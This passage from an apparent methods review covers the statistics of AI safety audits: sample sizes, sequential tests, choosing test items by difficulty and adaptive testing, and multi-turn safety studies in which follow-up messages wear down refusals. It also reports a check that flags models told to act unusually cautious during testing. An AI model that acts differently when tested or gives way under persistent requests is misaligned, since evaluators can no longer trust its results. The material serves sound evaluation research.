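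Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between results within a group. On one reading test, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. The correction needs enough groups, and Qiu found that a related method, resampling whole groups, still gave too little coverage with ten templates. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other scenarios and widens the interval accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the maths problems.

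### How many runs per scenario

Let c be the cost of writing and checking one scenario, and r the cost of running it once. The budget is S(c + Rr), so for a fixed budget the variance of the mean is proportional to

(B + W/R)(c + Rr) = Bc + Wr + BRr + Wc/R.

The first two terms don't depend on R. The third grows with R and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

R = √((c/r) × (W/B)).

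R counts every run of a scenario, including the first. If a person spends 12 minutes on each scenario at $50 an hour, c is $10. With r at $0.98 and the variances above, R is √(10.2 × 1.11) = 3.4. The table shows what a budget of about $2,590 buys.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 200 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 173 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 130 | 2.7 points |

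The exact number of runs per scenario matters little near the best value. If a model writes the scenarios for a few cents each, the formula gives less than one run per scenario, so the evaluator should run each once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar result for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to spend the budget on new questions first, and on new wordings only when the questions ran out.

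The evaluator still needs some reruns to estimate B and W, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per problem. Reruns also matter when the evaluator wants a verdict on each scenario, such as when deciding which failures to fix. In Larsen's data for one small model, a single reply matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5% of requests, and three replies matched it for 95%.

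Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between scenarios. Suppose that failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero each scenario would always fail or never fail, which triples B from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, so the evaluator gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance with reruns. For multiple-choice items answered without reasoning, Miller suggests reading the model's probability for each letter, which removes W without changing the model.

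### When the set of scenarios is fixed

Sometimes the claim concerns only the scenarios in the test set, for example when a developer checks whether a new version does better than the last on the company's standard set. If the evaluator runs all of them, differences between scenarios no longer add error, and the variance of the mean is W/(SR). In the example with 170 scenarios and ten runs each, the margin falls from 2.4 points to 0.75. Treating all the conversations as independent gives a margin of 1.0, which is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios and too wide for a claim about these ones. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions.

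If the evaluator runs only S of the N scenarios in the set, the part of the variance due to B is (1 − S/N)B/S, a standard result that *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) applies to tests of this kind. This part is zero when S = N, so if the scenarios already exist, it is better to run each one once before rerunning any. After that, the number of reruns determines the precision.

The variance falls fastest if each scenario's number of runs is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is its failure rate. A scenario that fails half the time then gets 3.6 times as many runs as one that fails 2% of the time. But the evaluator has to estimate q first, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that using a small pilot to do so can make this allocation worse than equal reruns. For example, a scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of passing all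 three runs of a pilot. Its estimated failure rate would then be zero, and the rule would give it no more runs.

### Stopping early

Evaluators tend to look at results as they arrive and want to stop once the answer seems clear. Stopping this way increases the error rate of a test designed for a fixed sample size, because every look is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold.

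Extending a test after seeing its results can raise the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose an evaluator plans to rule out a 1% failure rate with 299 clean conversations, but one of them fails. They then run 174 more without a failure and pass the model because one failure in 473 also meets the 95% standard. Either plan alone would pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% about 5% of the time, but using the second as a fallback raises that to 7.6%. When comparing averages, testing at five evenly spaced points during data collection raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%, and an evaluator who keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely will eventually get one.

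Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets an evaluator check the results after every conversation. Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. A failure is five times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 1%, so each failure multiplies the score by 5. Each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The evaluator blocks the model if the score reaches 20 and clears it if the score falls to 1/20.

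If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A positive score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however often the evaluator checks it. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 5%.

The test needs 73 clean conversations to clear a model, compared with 59 for a fixed sample that rules out a 5% failure rate, but it lets the evaluator continue after a failure. Each failure adds 39 to the number of clean conversations needed. The test takes about 115 conversations on average for a model with a 1% failure rate and about 80 for one with a 5% rate. A fixed sample with the same limits on both kinds of error needs 181. Models with rates between 1% and 5% tend to take longer, and the test may clear or reject them.

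A *confidence sequence* extends this idea to estimates. In the method Hsu and Shekhar (2026) describe in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the evaluator keeps a separate score of the evidence against each possible rate and discards a rate when its score reaches 20. The remaining rates form an interval, and the chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 5%. The interval is wider than one for a fixed sample. In a simple version that gives all alternative rates equal weight, 300 clean conversations rule out rates above 2.9%, compared with 1% for a fixed sample. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies related methods to rankings, with every model answering the whole test again in each round.

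*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach in which the evaluator stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough. It justifies this by arguing that the evidence in the data does not depend on why the evaluator stopped. The argument is coherent, but the approach does not limit how often a long series of audits will raise false alarms, which a regulator may care about more.

Both approaches can fail if the evaluator runs the scenarios in a convenient order. If the easy ones come first, the audit may stop before it reaches the hard ones, so the evaluator should randomize the order. The model must also stay the same throughout, and the evaluator should not count reruns of one scenario as separate steps.

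### What the sample must represent

Even a very narrow interval describes only the population that the scenarios came from. Miller treats test questions as random draws from a larger, imaginary set of similar questions. Scenarios that a team writes by hand aren't drawn at random, and the imaginary set is at best whatever the same team would have written with more time. When a model writes the scenarios, the population is what that model would produce from the same instructions, and neither population is a random sample of what users do.

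The failure rate in an audit can be very different from the rate in real use. Suppose that half of an audit's scenarios involve users in a mental health crisis, where the target fails 10% of the time, and half involve ordinary requests, where it never fails. The audit reports a 5% failure rate. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves such a crisis, the rate in real use is 0.01%. An evaluator who knows how common each type of conversation is can correct for this by weighting the results, as long as the scenarios within each type resemble real conversations. A developer can also sample conversations at random from its own records, which outside evaluators usually cannot do.

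Kaur compared the requests in two safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A clean result on such requests doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in ordinary use, unless the evaluator can argue that the two are connected. The tests can still be useful, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. It is harder to check how well the requests do this because, as far as Kaur knows, there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

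## Choosing which test items to run

An evaluator who can run only 100 items from a set of 500 can draw them at random or use earlier models' results to choose them. Either way, the aim is usually to estimate the score the target model would have got on all 500. The methods below are ordered from least to most past data needed, and several use a formula to estimate the full score. Researchers developed most of them on ability tests, where a pass is a correct answer, while in a safety test a pass is usually a safe reply.

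### Random sampling

Random sampling needs no past data. The evaluator estimates the target's score as the share of sampled items it passes. With 100 items from a large set and a true score of 70%, the estimate is off by about 3.7 percentage points on average. The evaluator can also compute a confidence interval from the sample alone, which is harder with a subset chosen for its properties.

### Stratifying by difficulty

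Suppose 60% of a test's items are easy, with a 90% pass rate, and 40% are hard, with a 20% pass rate. The full score is 62%. A random sample of ten may contain six hard items, which makes the target look worse than it is. An evaluator who always takes six easy items and four hard ones removes this source of error. For k items, the variance of the estimate falls by half, from 0.236/k to 0.118/k, so half as many items give the same precision.

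To group test items by difficulty, the evaluator needs each item's pass rate among earlier models. The evaluator then runs a sample from each group and averages the group scores, weighting each by the group's share of the full set. This method helps less if different items are hard for the new target model.

### Representative items found by clustering

Two items can have the same pass rate even if different models fail them. Anchor Points, a method that Vivek and colleagues published in 2023, therefore describes each item by how each earlier model did on it. It groups items with similar patterns and keeps one item from the middle of each group. If a group contains 40 of a test's 1,000 items, the item kept from it counts for 4% of the estimated score. The method requires results from at least ten or so earlier models on every item.

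A new test has no such results. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead groups items by their content. A language model rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social sciences, and the method clusters items with similar ratings. To estimate the full score, it combines the weighted average on the selected items with predictions for the unused ones, based on how the target's success varies with each demand. With 0.25% of the items in a collection of six ability tests, the average error was 3.2%. An evaluator could use the same approach to spread a subset of audit scenarios over topics and settings, but Bean and colleagues tested it only on ability.

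### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the design of exams for people. It gives each model one number, its ability θ, and each item two, its difficulty b and its discrimination a. In this two-parameter version, the chance that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing it. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around that point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 62% of the time if a is 0.5 and 95% of the time if a is 3. A simpler version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every item. In a safety test, "ability" only means a tendency to give the replies that the test rewards, such as refusals.

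Software fits these numbers to a table of earlier models' passes and failures. The evaluator then runs a subset of items on the new target and finds the θ that best fits the results, keeping the items' numbers fixed. The formula uses this θ to predict the target's chance of passing each item that was not run. The estimated full score is the average over all items, using real results for the items that were run and predicted chances for the rest. tinyBenchmarks, which Maia Polo and colleagues published in 2024, clusters items by their fitted numbers. One version of its estimate blends the IRT prediction with the weighted average from the clusters.

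Fitting two numbers per item requires results from many earlier models. tinyBenchmarks used about 300 models, and a later method, metabench, used more than 5,000. With fewer models, an item that happens to separate them neatly gets a very high discrimination estimate, and an evaluator looking for discriminating items will choose it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models, split them into halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. A statistical penalty on extreme values raised this to 68%.

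### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses each item in light of the results so far. At each step the evaluator runs the item with the most *Fisher information*, a measure of how much the result will narrow down θ:

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information when the chance of a pass, P, is 50%, because a result the evaluator could have predicted adds little. This is where P(1 − P) is largest. Items with higher discrimination also give more information.

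Take a test of four harmful requests, where a pass is a refusal:

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | (already used) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test starts at θ = 0, the average for earlier models, where item 1 has the most information. If the target refuses, the new estimate is the θ that maximises the probability of that refusal multiplied by a standard bell curve, which represents the spread of earlier models. Without the bell curve, a single refusal would send the estimate to infinity. The maximum is where 2(1 − P) = θ, which gives θ = 0.52.

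Item 2 is now the most informative. The target complies with this request, which counts as a failure, and repeating the calculation with both results lowers the estimate to 0.31. If the evaluator stops here, the formula gives the target a 93% chance of passing item 3 and a 54% chance of passing item 4. The estimated full score is (1 + 0 + 0.93 + 0.54)/4, or 62%.

The target passed one of the two items it was given. Adaptive testing favours items that a model has a roughly even chance of passing, so the raw pass rate tends towards 50% for good and bad models alike. The evaluator must therefore use the reconstructed score instead of the raw pass rate.

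### A comparison on a production agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares these methods, except clustering by content, on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test new versions on 519 questions. Each run takes about three hours, and an automated grader passes or fails each answer. The questions test ability rather than safety, but an auditor who has to check every new version faces the same problem.

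The study used 574 past runs from 52 days. She and Lin chose questions and fitted formulas on the 287 runs from the first 28 days, then measured errors on the 287 later runs. Splitting by date is a fair test because an evaluator choosing questions never has results from future versions.

They also tried reusing old outcomes. If the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed a question in the previous seven days, they recorded its usual result instead of running it again. A looser definition of "nearly always" let them run fewer questions.

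The table gives the average score error in percentage points and the rank agreement (Spearman's correlation) with the full test. For the fixed subsets, it uses the blended estimate.

| Method | Error, 100 questions | 200 | 300 | Rank agreement, 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.975 |
| Stratified by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
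| Clustered by past results | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
| Clustered by IRT values | 2.88 | 2.07 | 1.50 | 0.907 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.923 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.992 |
| Old outcomes reused (about 105, 201 and 299 questions run) | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 | 0.904 | 0.963 | 0.984 |

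The most accurate method was adaptive testing that models several abilities per run, so it can account for an agent that improves at one kind of question and gets worse at another. With 100 questions, it was nearly as accurate as random sampling with 200. Adaptive testing with a single ability, the Rasch version, was no better than random sampling at 100 questions and clearly worse at 50, where its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random sampling.

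Both kinds of clustering produced larger score errors than random sampling at 200 and 300 questions. She and Lin suggest that successive versions of one agent produce fewer distinct patterns of results than the varied models used for tinyBenchmarks, which makes the fitted values less reliable.

Reusing old outcomes estimated scores poorly but ranked runs well. At about 200 questions, its error was more than twice that of random sampling, but its rank agreement was slightly higher. A likely reason is that it counts probable passes as certain. If 100 questions each have an 85% pass rate, reuse counts 100 passes for every run instead of about 85. An error that is similar for every run shifts the scores without changing their order.

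Despite these results, She and Lin deployed the subsets stratified by difficulty, in sizes from 100 to 400, because their system runs questions in parallel and adaptive testing needs each answer before it can choose the next question. A fixed subset also makes the workload predictable and lets developers see which questions a new version has started to fail. At 200 questions, the fixed subset was 0.37 points less accurate than adaptive testing.

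The choice between fewer adaptive questions and more fixed ones also arises in single-turn tests run through a paid service, because an adaptive test can't use the half-price batch discount. A hundred adaptive questions would cost as much as 200 fixed ones, and in She and Lin's data the 200 fixed questions had a smaller error (1.40 points) than the 100 adaptive ones (1.97 points).

The stratified subset needed little past data. When She and Lin rebuilt it from 14 runs on a single day, the error at 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with all 287 runs. Without recalibration, it also had a lower error than random sampling on 299 runs of five other families of agents, at 1.47 points against 1.86. In one of those families, with 51 runs, however, its rank agreement was only 0.51, compared with 0.62 for random sampling. The study also didn't test whether a subset would catch a version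 that has become worse, which may be what a developer cares about most.

### Early successes and later comparisons

The first studies suggested that small subsets could replace almost any test. Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that the computation needed to run the HELM test suite could be cut by a factor of 100 to 200 with nearly the same ranking. Their Flash-HELM procedure first tests every model using little computation, then uses more only on the leading models. Anchor Points ranked 87 combinations of models and prompts on a language-understanding test using between 1 and 30 items. tinyBenchmarks estimated MMLU scores from 100 of the test's 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%.

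These results showed that the tests contained far more items than a ranking needs, but not how much of the saving came from choosing the right items. In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) studied how many items to keep rather than which ones. Using seven models' results on each test, they drew 10,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and recorded the largest score error among the models for each subset. They stopped increasing the size when another step lowered the 95th percentile of that error by less than one point.

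One study cut a school maths test from 1,319 questions to 400, an instruction-following test from 541 to 250, and MMLU to 1,500. At those sizes, random sampling, stratifying by category and clustering by meaning did about equally well. All three had an average error of 0.85 points on MMLU, and they differed by less than 0.2 points on the other two tests.

The stopping rule depends on how fast the error is falling, so the error can still be large when the rule is met. On the instruction test, 1 in 20 random subsets gave a score that was off by 4.5 points or more for at least one of the seven models. An evaluator who needs a particular accuracy should set a limit on the error itself.

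When Das and colleagues also ran tinyBenchmarks on their models, its average error on MMLU was 5.26 points, well above the original 2%, and one model's score was wrong by 17 points. For models with these scores, 100 random questions should give an average error of about 3.6 points. Without the worst model, tinyBenchmarks would have averaged about 3.3, roughly the same as random sampling. Das and colleagues' own subset had an error 12 times smaller than tinyBenchmarks, but it also had 15 times as many questions, and that increase alone would cut a random sample's error almost fourfold.

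Selection can also do worse than random sampling. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, used Fisher information to select subsets of 50 to 1,000 items from 29,309 ability-test items, then compared how each subset ranked 12 models with the ranking from all the items. Random subsets matched the full ranking better in 19 of 20 comparisons, which varied the subset size, selection rule and scoring method. The difference in the remaining comparison was negligible. With 1,000 items scored by simple accuracy, the usual selection rule reached a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for random subsets.

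Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted formula, so any reasonable subset could easily recover it. This explains why random subsets did well, but not why the selected ones did worse. That may be partly because an item is highly informative only near its own difficulty. At the strongest model's ability, 88% of items gave almost no information, so a subset chosen for one ability can be nearly useless for others. A version of the selection method that allowed for uncertainty about each item's difficulty did better, but not reliably better than random selection. The full ranking was also uncertain, since only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly different.

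### Results on safety tests

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety tests. They fitted the item values on some models and measured rank agreement on ten others, averaging over many such splits. For each test, the table shows the results at the smallest size they tried where adaptive testing reached an agreement of 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the results at the size where they stopped.

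| Test | All items | Items run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The gains on the first three tests are large, but they fade. On AIR-Bench, a set of adversarial requests covering 314 kinds of risk, random sampling caught up at about 50 items. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random sampling reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. SafetyBench had results for only 29 models, which left 19 for fitting 11,435 items. Adaptive testing did slightly better than random sampling on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge with the same number of models and far fewer items.

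Spagliardi and colleagues propose predicting the gain from adaptive testing by checking how much discrimination varies between items. If a few items are far more discriminating than the rest, choosing them should help. SimpleSafetyTests doesn't fit this rule, because adaptive testing helped even though the items are fairly uniform.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured score error as well as rankings on eight safety tests. On three of them, including HarmBench, ten adaptively chosen items gave an error 18 to 34% lower than ten random ones. The 97 to 99% cut in cost they report comes from running only ten items, so random sampling achieves it too. Since a random sample's error falls with the square root of its size, choosing items adaptively reduced the error about as much as adding 5 to 13 random items would. At 50 items, random sampling was as good or better on five of the eight tests.

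Their results also show why an evaluator should choose a separate subset of items for each behaviour. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A single "safety ability" would mix these two behaviours. Rank agreement on TruthfulQA was 0.73 with a subset for truthfulness, but 0.60 when the same number of items covered all eight tests.

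Neither study covers long audits. Both used tests in which every model receives the same prompts, unlike a Petri audit. Few organisations have comparable audits of even 20 earlier models, so stratifying audit scenarios by past average score is probably the most that the available data can support.

### When selection pays

The error of a random sample keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds items. A method that relies on a fitted formula has a smaller error at first if the formula is good, but if the formula is bad, adding items doesn't remove its bias unless those items make up much of the full set. Choosing items rather than sampling them at random therefore helps most when the evaluator can run only a small fraction of a large set, perhaps 10 to 50 items out of thousands, and has item-by-item results from many models similar to the new one.

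Spagliardi and colleagues add that the method should be used repeatedly, since fitting the item values requires running the full test on every calibration model. Stratifying by difficulty needs much less data because it uses one number per item. For a single audit with no past results, random sampling is the sensible default.

### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face reports that question sets have been shrunk 100- to 200-fold with rankings preserved, but agent tests only 2- to 3.5-fold. The agent tests were shortened by keeping only tasks that 30 to 70% of past attempts solved. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares a similar filter with random, stratified and other selections, and uses it only for tests with enough tasks of middling difficulty. When discrimination is equal, these tasks provide the most Fisher information, which is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is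 the pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate and less than 0.05 at 95%.

Much of the difference between the two figures is due to the size of the original tests. The number of items an evaluator needs depends mainly on the precision required, so a larger test can be cut by a larger factor. Das and colleagues' method shrank MMLU ninefold but the instruction test only about twofold. Some agent tests have only about 50 tasks, so they can't be cut a hundredfold.

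Agents also vary more from one attempt to the next, because a long task has more points where chance can change the outcome. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% in single attempts to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running a few tasks once each can't rank such agents reliably. Shortening the list of tasks also doesn't make each remaining task cheaper to run.

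A full audit resembles an agent test in these respects. If the same limits apply, an evaluator could cut Petri's 170 scenarios to between 49 and 85, which would reduce the $1,658 bill in the worked example to between $474 and $829. Larger savings would require changing the conversations or how they are graded.

### Signs that a subset is failing

A subset of test items may be less accurate for a new model that differs from those used for calibration. Das and colleagues' 250-question subset of the instruction test was off by 1.8 points for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and by 8.2 points for a version compressed to run on laptop chips. The MMLU subset was still off by less than one point for the compressed version.

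One warning sign is that a target fails items most models pass and passes items most models fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this with a *person-fit* statistic, which compares a model's pattern of results with the one IRT predicts. They instructed models to be unusually cautious during testing and set the threshold so that the statistic flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which it applied to everything. A uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability, so detecting it requires a comparison with the model's earlier results. The check used 196 items, and a ten-item test would provide much less evidence.

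Calibration can also remove the items that matter most to an auditor. Both safety studies dropped items on which the calibration models' results did not vary, since such items can't help rank those models. But these include scenarios that every earlier model handled safely, where a new failure would be most important. An evaluator can keep a random sample of such scenarios in every audit and count them separately.

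Rankings can be correct even when the scores are wrong, as happened when She and Lin reused old outcomes. Evaluators can detect this only by occasionally running the full test and comparing its score with the subset's estimate. They can subtract a gap that stays the same, but if it changes from version to version, they can't use the subset to tell whether a model meets a fixed limit. She and Lin recommend running the full test regularly and recalibrating after any major change to the agent's model, instructions or tools.

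A fixed subset also becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it. In a 100-question subset of She and Lin's test, each question represents about five in the full test. A developer who corrects the model's answers to ten of them individually raises the estimated score by ten points, but the full score by only two. If the subset score rises but the score on a fresh random sample of the other questions does not, this suggests that developers have optimised for the subset. Replacing part of the subset at random for each release makes it harder to optimise for, but also makes comparisons between versions less exact.

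## Using short conversations in place of long ones

An evaluator can also save money by shortening the conversations, and there are three ways to do it.

The simplest short test is to ask only the opening question and grade the reply. This assumes that a target fails because of what the user asks for, so a target that handles the first request safely will also handle the follow-ups safely. For the manic user, the test would end after the target replies to the first message about the savings account.

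An evaluator can also hold a real conversation but stop after a few turns. This assumes that most failures come early, or that the first few turns show how often later failures will occur.

Finally, the evaluator can show the target a conversation that already exists and grade only its next reply. The earlier messages may come from a company's records, an audit of another model, or a writer. The evaluator can then test behaviour deep into a conversation by sampling only one reply, but has to assume that the reply doesn't depend on whether the target wrote the assistant's earlier messages.

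The table applies each method to the worked example of 1,700 conversations, with caching.

| Method | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, 30 turns | $1,658 | |
| Opening question only | $153 | 91% |
| Three turns | $268 | 84% |
| One reply to an existing 29-turn conversation | $350 | 79% |

Most of the $153 pays for the judge, whose instructions and written scores don't get shorter when the conversation does. The batch discount would halve the cost of the opening-question test and the existing-conversation test.

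### What the opening question misses

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether models keep refusing unsafe medical advice when a user asks again. They wrote 500 conversations of three turns each. The user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves, and asks for help with medication, then sends two follow-up messages with the same aim. Eight models received identical user messages, but each model's context included its own earlier replies. GPT-4o graded a reply as unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan.

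Across the 4,000 conversations, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations, so testing only the opening question would have missed nearly two-thirds of the conversations that failed. Of the conversations with a safe first reply, 61.4% later had an unsafe one, which Jamil and Schmitt call a collapse.

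Grading only the last reply would also have missed failures. In 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, the third reply was safe, but the user had already received the unsafe advice. An evaluator who shortens a test therefore has to decide whether the full audit counts only conversations that end with an unsafe reply or all conversations that contain one.

Two other studies found a similar rise over longer conversations. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play AI companions, such as a friend or romantic partner, in 1,300 settings. A language model played the user and steered each conversation towards one harmful behaviour. The average failure rate was 9.8% in one-turn conversations, 19.7% with three turns, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven.

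In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that accept images as well as text. They turned each of 2,000 harmful requests into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. The average failure rate was 19.0% for the single request, then 33.2%, 43.7%, 44.7% and 49.1% as the dialogues grew longer.

In all three studies, the average failure rate at full length was between 2.6 and 2.9 times the rate for a single question. This ratio varies too much between models for the average to reliably convert one model's single-question score into a full-length rate. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick and 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the companion study, it ranges from 2.2 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite to 7.0 for MiniMax-M3.

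A short test can also overstate a problem, as single-turn tests tended to do for the self-favouring bias that Gupta and colleagues measured.

### Where short conversations were enough

Short conversations work better for ranking models, which doesn't require accurate scores. Jamil and Schmitt found a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between the first-turn ranking and the ranking by collapse rate, with 4 of the 28 pairs of models changing order. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%) but had a higher collapse rate (96.2% against 70.9%).

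The collapse rate leaves out conversations that failed at the first turn, which a full audit would normally count. If the full result is measured as the share of conversations with any unsafe reply, the correlation rises to 0.88 and only three pairs of models change order. Results from the first turn alone put the four safest models in the correct order.

Adding one or two more turns brought the ranking even closer to the full-length result. The table compares the two kinds of short test in all three studies, with rank agreement calculated from the published rates.

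| Study and full length | Failure rate: opening only | Short conversation | Full length | Rank agreement: opening only | Short conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt, 3 turns | 26.4% | 66.0% (2 turns) | 71.6% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Liao and colleagues, 7 turns | 9.8% | 19.7% (3 turns) | 28.1% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 turns | 19.0% | 33.2% (2 turns) | 49.1% | 0.67 | 0.90 |

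In the medication study, 92% of the conversations that failed within three turns had already failed by the second turn. The two-turn ranking had one pair in the wrong order, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and their two-turn results differed by only 4 conversations out of 500. The two-turn score was less reliable as an estimate of an individual model's three-turn failure rate. DeepSeek's failure rate was 74.8% after two turns and 86.6% after three.

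Some of this agreement is automatic, because the two-turn results come from the first two turns of the same conversations. The companion study is stronger evidence because Liao and colleagues generated new dialogues for each length. Its three-turn and seven-turn rankings differed only in the order of three models, whose seven-turn failure rates were between 8.1% and 9.9%. Those rates are close enough that chance could easily change the order.

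Longer conversations can reveal differences between models that one-turn tests miss. MiniMax-M3 was the second-safest of the ten companion models after one turn, at 2.6%, but it was fifth after three turns, at 10.3%, and after seven, at 18.5%. An evaluator comparing it with MiMo V2.6 Pro on one-turn results would have seen almost no difference, although MiMo's seven-turn rate was only 9.9%.

The models differ widely, which makes it easier for a short test to tell them apart. In the companion study, failure rates at seven turns range from 5% to 58%. None of the three studies shows that a short conversation can distinguish two versions of the same model.

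### Separating length from content

A long conversation has more replies than a short one, and usually different requests too. If a single-turn test and a multi-turn test give different results, either difference could be the cause.

In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on 715 single questions and 100 four-turn conversations. Both parts covered the same ten areas of risk, such as privacy and meeting strangers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, but some models ranked very differently on the two parts. GLM-4-32B was sixth on single questions and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

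The two parts contain different items, so Wang and colleagues warn against treating the gap in scores as the effect of extra turns. They also wrote the conversations so that a model could judge the risk only by using earlier messages, an ability that the single questions didn't test. With only 100 conversations, chance probably accounts for some of the changes in rank. The correlation therefore shows how poorly one single-turn test can substitute for a different multi-turn test, but not how much an evaluator loses by cutting conversations short.

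Jamil and Schmitt's data come closer to separating the effect of what the user says from the effect of when they say it, because the same seven types of follow-up appear at both the second and third turns. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% for the least effective type to 79.9% for the most effective. Moving a type from the second turn to the third changed its rate by at most 27 percentage points. The type of follow-up therefore mattered more than the turn, although this comparison is approximate because the researchers didn't assign the types to scenarios at random.

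In the same data, unsafe replies became less common at the third turn, but not because the third messages included more of the less effective types. If each type had kept its second-turn rate, the third-turn mix would have produced 53.8% unsafe replies in these conversations, almost exactly the second-turn figure. The actual share was 43.3%. That leaves the wording of individual messages or the effect of the earlier conversation as possible explanations.

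An evaluator limited to two turns should therefore put effort into the second message. Using only the least effective type of follow-up would find about a quarter as many second-turn failures as using only the most effective type. Varying the follow-ups across scenarios keeps the result from depending on one type.

### Predicting later turns from early ones

More conversations fail as they get longer even if the target doesn't become less safe, because each reply is another chance to fail. To separate these effects, let h₁ be the chance that the first reply is a failure, h₂ the chance that the second is a failure given that the first was not, and so on. The share of conversations with at least one failure by turn T is

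F = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

If a model that hasn't yet failed has the same chance h of failing at every turn, the chance of a failure by turn T is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. When h is 10%, 27% of conversations contain a failure by turn 3 and 65% by turn 10.

Jamil and Schmitt's counts show that the chance was far from constant:

| Turn | Conversations with no failure so far | First failures at this turn | Chance |
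|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% |
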